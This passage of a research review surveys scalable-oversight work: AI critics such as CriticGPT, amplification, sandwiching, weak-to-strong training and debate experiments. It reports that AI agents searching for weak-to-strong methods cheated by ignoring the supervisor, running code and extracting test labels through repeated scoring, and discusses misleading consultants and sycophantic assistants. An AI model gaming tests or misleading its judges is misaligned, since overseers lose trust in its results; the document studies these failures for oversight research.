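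The model's estimates picked better summaries than its critiques did, and the advantage was about the same for small and large models. Among the artificial tasks, the gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but critiques did better than estimates on addition problems and reading comprehension. Some of the gap may be harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of a careless labeler and predict that the summary has a flaw without identifying it. But they found no clear sign that making models larger would be enough to close the gap.

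### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic with RLHF instead of imitation, and moved from summaries to computer code. The difficulty was that contractors can't rate a critique properly if they don't know which bugs the code contains. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, solved this by planting the bugs:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes it as a reviewer would.
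2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and tries to make sure that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks several critiques, knowing what they should have found.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the critic trains against it.

The resulting critic, CriticGPT, found far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The paper's abstract puts that preference at 63% for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, but OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, so it isn't clear how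 well the critic did against people on these bugs.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Making it report more problems turned up more real bugs and more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many problems as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Nobody knew which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding false ones would be best for training, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each setting.

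The team also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, people rechecked the answer, and in 24% of cases they agreed it deserved a substantially lower rating. Without the critic, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison is not quite even because the critic had selected the suspicious answers, though finding such answers is a large part of a critic's purpose.

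The project didn't test whether labels made with the critic's help train a better model. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal experiment but too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They noted that it might not, because a critic with consistent biases would pass them on to the labels, and training would then reinforce them.

OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024 and said it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped OpenAI's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were writing about code review for programmers, so the remark doesn't show how far the labeling plan got.

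OpenAI's code reviewer was part of GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming. Unlike CriticGPT, it could look through a whole codebase and run the code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change made inside the company. Programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of its comments. The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They treated supplying reward during training as a separate job, for which they wanted a checker that caught more bugs even if it raised more false alarms, since a missed bug does more harm there.

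The reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code, so the two may share blind spots. On code that Codex had written, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that oversight had not weakened much. But the figures cover only the problems that the reviewer raised, so a bug that both the model and the programmer missed would not appear in them.

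### Why direct work on amplification thinned out

Work on critics had a clear next step at each stage, but work on amplification did not. An undated forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, noted how little research on the method there seemed to be. Its writer attributed much of the pessimism about it to Ought's results.

Those results do point to a real difficulty with amplification, which needs small questions that someone can answer without seeing the rest. In both the film reviews and the novels, the meaning of a line often depended on text elsewhere. Some questions also don't get easier when people split them. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which leads to complex economic questions, which in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. The other difficulty is that errors can grow as answers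 are combined. Training kept errors under control in the toy tasks of 2018, where each small question had a definite answer, but in the book project they grew from level to level.

Ought's experiments are weak evidence against amplification itself, though. The forum post points out that Ought wanted pieces that people could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. Twenty-two people working on one tree for two months are also far too few to represent the exponentially large team that amplification was supposed to imitate. But Ought failed to produce the positive evidence that might have persuaded a developer to pay for something bigger.

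Ordinary training also removed much of the practical need to split tasks up. GPT-3 had to summarize novels in pieces because it could read only a few pages at once. Current models can take in a whole novel, so developers no longer need to split it up to get a summary. People still need something like that breakdown to check the summary, but the extra work is much harder to justify when the output already looks good.

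### Splitting without supervision

Splitting tasks up has since come back as a way to make models more capable. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, learn to plan, divide problems and correct themselves. Developers also run groups of AI agents in which one agent divides a job and hands out the parts. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) treats reasoning models as evidence that AI can learn to split tasks up, which people find hard when the tasks are complex. Letting a model reason at length and then training it to give the conclusion directly also resembles the amplification loop.

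But reasoning models learn mainly from verifiable rewards. A model earns the reward if its final answer is right, however it divided the problem and whether or not anyone can follow the steps. In amplification, the reason to trust the answer was that a person had chosen the questions and combined the replies. A reasoning model could total the town budget correctly by a route that the councillor can't follow. She can still check the total, but she can't check a forecast of next year's tax income in the same way, because she has no correct answer to compare it with.

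Several proposals from 2025 try to make splitting tasks useful for supervision again. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* suggests training a strong model to divide a task into parts that an AI of roughly human ability can judge. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, keeps the idea under the name "amplified oversight", which means reducing any question that is too hard to supervise to questions that people can probably supervise. The plan aims for a signal as good as if the overseer understood all the reasons behind the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it.

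*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision among specialists, rather than dividing the task, for problems that no single expert can fully check. Each specialist only has to rule out answers within their own field. A cardiologist might not know what illness a patient has but be sure it isn't a heart condition. Such labels carry less information than correct answers, but nobody has to break the problem into parts to get them.

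Critics have also developed further, and by 2026 they were used in debate training, where the opponent does the criticizing. The recursive part of recursive reward modeling is less advanced. McAleese and colleagues called their critic only the first step, and didn't know when a second would be worthwhile or whether critics could support it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tried a related idea, asking evaluators to judge critiques of critiques. This helped when people did the judging, perhaps because comparing two critiques is easier than rating an answer from scratch. When AI systems filled every role, they still needed training to match what people had achieved.

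## What did sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments find?

A test of scalable oversight needs a task that the supervisor can't judge but someone else can, so that researchers can learn whether the supervision worked. Two kinds of experiment meet both conditions. In sandwiching, people supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small AI model supervises a larger one, and the researchers have the correct answers.

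### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) started from the observation that GPT-3 could probably have given better health advice than most people who give it on Reddit, because it had been trained on far more text about illness than they had read. But it had learned to continue text the way a random internet user might, and its answers often sounded like that user's. Training it to give the better advice requires a signal that someone without medical knowledge can't reliably provide.

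Cotra suggested placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group shows what good work looks like. Cotra gave three examples:

- Software engineers train a model to write short programs. Other people then try to get equally good programs from it without knowing how to code.
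- Experts train a model to answer long questions in economics or physics. People who know very little about the subject try to match the result.
- Bilingual speakers train a model to translate between English and French. People who speak only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary for the other, try to do as well.

Cotra expected the less capable group to need the kinds of help proposed in 2018, such as models that explain technical terms or ways of splitting a problem among many people. In the discussion below the essay, she endorsed a strict rule that no data from the experts should be used in training.

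One commenter thought the problem was much older than AI, and gave the example of a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. Even after centuries of such arrangements, the commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that work that looks good without being good is a major problem, but thought that attempts at sandwiching could lead researchers to new ideas for solving it.

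Sandwiching also stops working once a model is better than every expert. Cotra answered that the techniques might keep working anyway. She saw no particular reason for tools that help people at several skill levels, in several fields, to fail just as models pass the best experts. That is a fair argument for a model slightly better than the experts, but it gives much less assurance about one that is far better.

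### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment at Anthropic in 2022. They hired ten people through a data-labeling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other five answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so even capable readers were non-experts on the story.

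Participants could chat with an RLHF-trained assistant that made frequent mistakes. The assistant could see the story but not the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could restart the conversation whenever they suspected the assistant was sticking to a false claim.

On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions and background before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also found it useful to turn the four choices into separate true-or-false questions, restarting the conversation each time, and to look for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for quotes they could check against the text. The assistant was worst at questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up. It also deferred to participants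 too easily, sometimes agreeing with their misunderstandings.

| | Exam questions | Stories, with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90% | 94% |

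A person chatting with the model did better than either alone, and closed about two-fifths of the gap between the best model result and the experts. So people can get reliable information out of an unreliable source by questioning it, even when they don't know the answer. But chat was meant as a baseline, so a debate or a critic that brought people to 75% on these exam questions would have been no improvement over chatting with the model.

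The experiment was also easier than the real problem. It involved no training, only questions and answers. The assistant had learned to be helpful and had no incentive to mislead anyone, whereas one side of a debate does. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, but nobody supervising a superhuman model would have this feedback. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best participant in each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they hardly counted as non-experts. But removing them made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

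The main obstacle to using such answers for training was overconfidence. With the assistant, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. The four-person vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong, so keeping only the most confident answers would still have left many wrong labels in the training data.

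### Small models supervising large ones

Experiments with people are slow, and people who are good at the task spoil them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small language model. The OpenAI team repeated three steps for each task:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
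2. Fine-tune a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a particular task.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

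Suppose a town council wants to sort residents' complaints into urgent and not urgent. The small model sorts 70% of them correctly. The strong model would sort 90% correctly if it trained on correct labels, and it reaches 85% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is (85 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.75, so the strong model has recovered three quarters of the gap. It would score 0 if it copied the small model perfectly, and below 0 if it did worse than the small model. PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. With a ceiling of 90%, improving from 88% to 89% gives a PGR of 0.5, and so does improving from 60% to 75%.

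Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong student model can outperform the labels it trains on because it already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, when it learned to predict text. The labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge to use. For example, the small supervisor model might label a complaint about brown tap water as not urgent because it contains no alarming words, but the student has already learned that brown water can be unsafe. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, then "urgent" is the simplest concept that fits most of the labels, and the student will apply it even to complaints that the supervisor mislabeled.

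The team tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
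| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Going up in small steps, with each model labeling for the next |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring the preferences |

The worst results came from reward modeling, the task closest to real use. Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why these results were so much worse than those on the language questions. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The extra training on conversations raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. But they never used these reward models to train another model, so they couldn't tell whether the improvement would hold when a model was trained to maximize their scores.

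#### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training pushes the student to match every label, so with unlimited examples it should end up copying the supervisor exactly. Even with limited examples, it starts to copy the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

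The researchers therefore added a second term to the training objective, the confidence loss. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label differs. If the student is fairly certain that brown water is urgent, the label "not urgent" no longer fully overrides that answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, which makes sense because the method only works if the student's own answers are more reliable than the labels. It could be harmful if the student is confidently wrong.

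#### Two ways the test is too easy

Burns and colleagues pointed out two differences between their setup and the real problem, either of which could make their results look too good.

A small model's errors may be hard for a student model to imitate. The larger the student, the less often it repeated its supervisor's mistakes. People's errors may be much easier to learn, because models train on enormous amounts of human writing and become very good at predicting what people think. A superhuman model trained on human judgments could simply learn to give the answer the evaluator would give.

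The second difference is that the student's pretraining text probably contained many questions similar to the test questions, with answers written by people. The labels then only had to bring out what the student had already learned. No text will contain worked examples of judgments that no person can make. Burns and colleagues found one encouraging sign in computer vision. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels, and these students still did much better than AlexNet.

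### Theory, replications and failures

Theorists soon tried to explain the effect. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) surveys several 2024 analyses in which training on weak labels is enough to produce it, each under its own simplifying assumptions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount on which they disagree. This result is closer to something a developer could use, because anyone can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But the assumptions are essential, because a student can also disagree with its supervisor by being wrong. The same analysis shows that using a poor supervisor or training the student for too long limits the gain.

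Too many weak labels can also eliminate the student's advantage over its supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student benefits most from an intermediate number of weakly labeled examples. The paper cites large experiments with language models in which adding more examples eventually eliminated the advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. This is awkward for developers, who are used to getting better results by adding data.

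*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the original explanation, in which weak labels bring out a feature that the strong model already contains. The analysis covers simple networks and shows that the right feature is brought out, but it does not show that the final answers are right.

Experiments support the idea that the model must already have the relevant knowledge. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models did well with weak supervision in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had prepared them for, but failed on graph problems. Llama models, which lacked that preparation, failed in all three areas. The failing models still gave varied answers, so a lack of variety couldn't explain the result. In mathematics, however, the Llama model's written reasoning was much less faithful. This makes the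 second difference noted by Burns and colleagues look serious. Weak-to-strong training appears to work best where developers need it least, on subjects that people have already written a lot about.

Students also have trouble when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a test on ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student did worse than its weak supervisor, so the PGR was negative. A supervisor of superhuman AI would also have to label work unlike anything it had learned to judge.

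For reward models, some of this loss comes from moving to new data rather than from weak labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates the two by testing three strong models on a new kind of preference data. The first was trained on correct labels for the new data, the second on correct labels for the old data, and the third on weak labels for the old data. The accuracy gap between the first two is the loss from moving to new data, and the gap between the last two is the loss from weak labels. Weak labels lowered accuracy by 1.15 percentage points with ordinary training, 1.05 with a confidence-based method, and 0.23 with a newer method called ANCHOR. Much of the remaining loss came from the move to new data, and correct labels for the old data wouldn't have prevented it. The small improvement from 1.15 to 1.05 also suggests that the confidence-based method, which was so effective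 on language questions, doesn't work well on every task.

#### Training without a supervisor

A strong model that already has the relevant knowledge may not need a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by a team from Anthropic and other organizations, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. The model labels the examples itself, and an algorithm searches for a set of labels where each is likely, according to the model, given the others. The model then trains on those labels. On three tasks (checking solutions to school mathematics problems, telling true answers from common misconceptions, and judging which reply is more helpful), this worked as well as training on trusted labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers. The researchers also built a reward model with the method and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

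Labels can be consistent with each other and still track the wrong feature. If half the council's complaints come from one neighborhood, sorting them by neighborhood would be just as consistent as sorting them by urgency. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested for this mistake with datasets in which some feature other than truth stood out. All the methods it covered did worse on these datasets, including some that learn from easy examples with reliable labels and are then applied to hard ones. The methods were also often overconfident on questions about values, which may have no correct answer. Combining several models helped with some of the distracting features but not all. Earlier evaluations had used tidier data, so their results may have been too optimistic. In real use, people would have no correct labels to compare against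 and might not notice the failure.

### AI agents looking for better methods

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to search for better weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces and a shared forum for findings. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) using labels from a model with half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap.

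In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did best when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

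Many of the agents' methods used the strong model's knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, used the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, then trained on the half of the data whose labels best matched those of similar examples. Another reached 0.93, partly by using the fact that the order of two replies shouldn't affect which is preferred. A researcher doesn't need to know which reply is better to detect that a model prefers whichever comes first. The confidence loss of 2023 relied on the same principle, that the student's predictions can help correct the supervisor's.

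The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, the agents could check their score as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. The 0.97 is therefore less informative than the results the researchers got when they tried the methods elsewhere.

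| Where the researchers tried the methods | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, same small models | PGR of 0.94 for the best method and 0.75 for the second |
| Programming, same small models | PGR of 0.47 for the best method, but the second made things worse |
| Chat preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system | Improvement of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance |

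The best method the agents found worked on both new tasks, so it was not specific to a single dataset. The second-best method relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for programming than for mathematics.

The gain disappeared in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which was closer to what a developer would need. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had reached 0.78 on the small models. The method requires the strong model to have a clear preference between replies before any training. On Anthropic's production data, that preference was too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited it poorly, since they only had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. The trial used one method and a simple prompt, so it can't rule out that others would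 work, but the gains on small models haven't yet carried over to a system like those people use.

The agents' scores also came from comparing predictions with correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. This let them discard methods that learned the supervisor's errors and keep those that didn't. Burns and colleagues had likewise checked against correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A developer with a superhuman model can use a method found this way, but can't repeat the search on a new task without correct answers for it.

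Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with transfer by choosing different problems. Their agents worked on ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement didn't generalize, which may partly explain why the earlier methods, developed on a single chat dataset, transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues picked these faults because success was measurable, and named scalable oversight as an example of a problem where the work is hard to supervise.

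### Better labels or better generalization

Debate tries to prevent labeling errors, while weak-to-strong training tries to produce a good model despite them. If the reader who preferred the water-mains report with the invented survey had watched a debate, an opponent would have pointed to the footnote on page 61, and the reader would have correctly chosen the other draft. Weak-to-strong training keeps the wrong label. It relies on the student to infer from thousands of such choices that the reader wants accurate reports, and to prefer them even where the reader didn't.

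Training a strong model on the reader's labels could work if the reader's mistakes were scattered, but they all favor confident drafts, so "sounds confident" fits the labels better than "is accurate". A strong model can distinguish the two and could learn either. Debate fails if the opponent can't find the flaw or the reader doesn't believe the objection, but it leaves a record of the argument that someone else can check. A student model that has learned the wrong idea from its labels may show no sign of it until someone learns the correct answers some other way.

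Weak-to-strong training has the practical advantage of taking no more of the reader's time. A developer could also combine it with debate, which would correct some of the labels before the student generalizes from the improved set. Burns and colleagues therefore regard the two approaches as complementary.

They may have more in common than the contrast suggests. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats debate and internal coherence maximization as versions of one process, which looks for the answers that best fit together according to a pretrained model. If this is right, a mistaken belief that fits well with everything else a model has learned might survive both a debate between two copies of the model and training on the model's own labels. Debate also has a judge who can correct mistakes, and researchers can measure how much debate helps the judge before they train anything.

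## What did trials with human and AI judges of debates find?

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers have two debaters argue over a question whose answer the researchers already know, then compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who had other help or none. After OpenAI's debates between people in 2019 and 2020, several groups ran such trials without training the debaters on the judges' verdicts, at first with people in every role and later with language models.

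### The common setup

Most of the early trials used QuALITY, the collection of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used for sandwiching. Researchers usually kept only the hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They cut the four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and gave each debater one to defend. Most of the stories are science fiction, so a judge can't answer from general knowledge.

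In the standard version, only the debaters can read the whole story. Researchers call this information asymmetry, and it stands in for the gap between a superhuman AI system and its supervisor. The debaters can quote the story, and the judge can see which quotes are genuine, so a debater can mislead the judge by leaving things out but not by inventing a quote.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would do no better than guessing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is right.

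### Arguments that made no difference

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used an easier version in which judges could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers, who each wrote a short argument for an assigned answer and supported it with up to three quotes. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended, 50 cents if it was wrong and 10 cents if it was correct. The judges were 194 people recruited online.

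| What judges had for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 68.0% |
| The story and the writers' quotes | 73.3% |
| The story, the quotes and the arguments | 71.7% |

These figures cover about half of the questions, but the order was the same for the rest. The quotes helped, but the arguments added nothing. One possible reason is that each writer worked alone, so neither argument answered the other. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

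The team therefore added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time the judges were 16 people who had done well in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the replies. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

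One question shows why a good reply may not help a judge much. It was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This was true, but no quote can show that something is missing from a story, so a judge had to search the story or take the writer's word.

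### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from New York University, made two changes, hiding the story completely from the judges and recruiting better debaters. The 19 participants, 12 of them students from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, and the judge decided when to stop. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, with people still judging.

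| Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

The ten-point advantage for debate between people was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some questions were flawed, so the researchers estimated that even a judge who had read the story would score only about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter than consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

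Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a judge learned, so the team also scored judges on their confidence. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability p after choosing t times to continue scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who is certain of the right answer scores 0, one who is evenly split scores −1, and one who gives the right answer only a 10% chance scores about −3.3. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions, judges averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. They would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and stopping there, because confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores by more than the information raised them.

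When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage, but this was largely because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one, perhaps because catching a clumsy lie is stronger evidence than failing to catch one. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated quotes it had already used, compared with 3% for people.

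The mistakes suggest that debate should improve as the debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse with more skilled consultants. In 52% of the human consultancies that misled the judge, the consultant had withheld the decisive evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do more often. In 46% of the debates that went wrong, the honest side had overlooked evidence it could have used, and a better debater would miss less. The comparison between people and GPT-4 fits this pattern, but the debate and consultancy conditions weren't perfectly matched. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

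### More persuasive AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested that prediction with language models as debaters. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument (32 in a few cases) and had another model, which hadn't seen the story, pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate had three rounds, and debates and consultancies had the same total word limit. The 21 human judges were chosen from 30 people for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the main test.

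| Help for the judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between guessing and reading.

Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and rated them by whom they beat, as in chess. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with the debater's rating. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The researchers had selected arguments only for persuasiveness, without using the correct answers, so the results directly supported the central claim of the 2018 debate proposal that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

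This support is limited because choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a debater than training it to win would. The models had also gone through RLHF, which tends to make them honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model without this tendency might defend wrong answers more convincingly.

For training labels, the judges' confidence may matter as much as their accuracy. Human judges tended to be underconfident after these debates, unlike the overconfident participants in the sandwiching experiment. When the researchers kept only answers given with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained and 94% of the answers were right. Combining the confidence of six judges raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

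### When the judge sees the same material

A superhuman AI system will have read things its supervisor hasn't, and it may also reason better about material they can both see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied both kinds of advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 128 questions from each of nine collections, with the same model or one of three weaker ones as the judge.

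On the three collections with a hidden text, debate again beat consultancy and unaided guessing, except that the weakest judge did no better than when it guessed. But every judge did best by reading the text itself. On five others, including mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy there, but the judges could now also answer the questions by themselves:

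| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped them slightly or not at all. Adding more rounds made no significant difference, and neither did picking the most persuasive of four arguments. On the ninth dataset, which combined text and images, debate was no better than having the judge answer alone.

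Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The researchers suspected that judging debates is unfamiliar to models because developers mostly tune and test them on answering questions directly. If so, training the judge might help.

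#### One critique instead of a debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on harder problems. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a visual rule from a few examples. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, marked the solution correct or incorrect. The proposer and critic chose their own positions. In consultancy, the same proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

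A judge who approves every solution can look accurate when most solutions are correct, so Elasky and colleagues used a stricter measure, macro-F1. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. The score for "correct" combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are approved. The score for "incorrect" does the same for rejections and incorrect solutions. If 80% of solutions are correct and the judge approves every solution, accuracy is 80%. But F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

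| Task | Debaters | Judge | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

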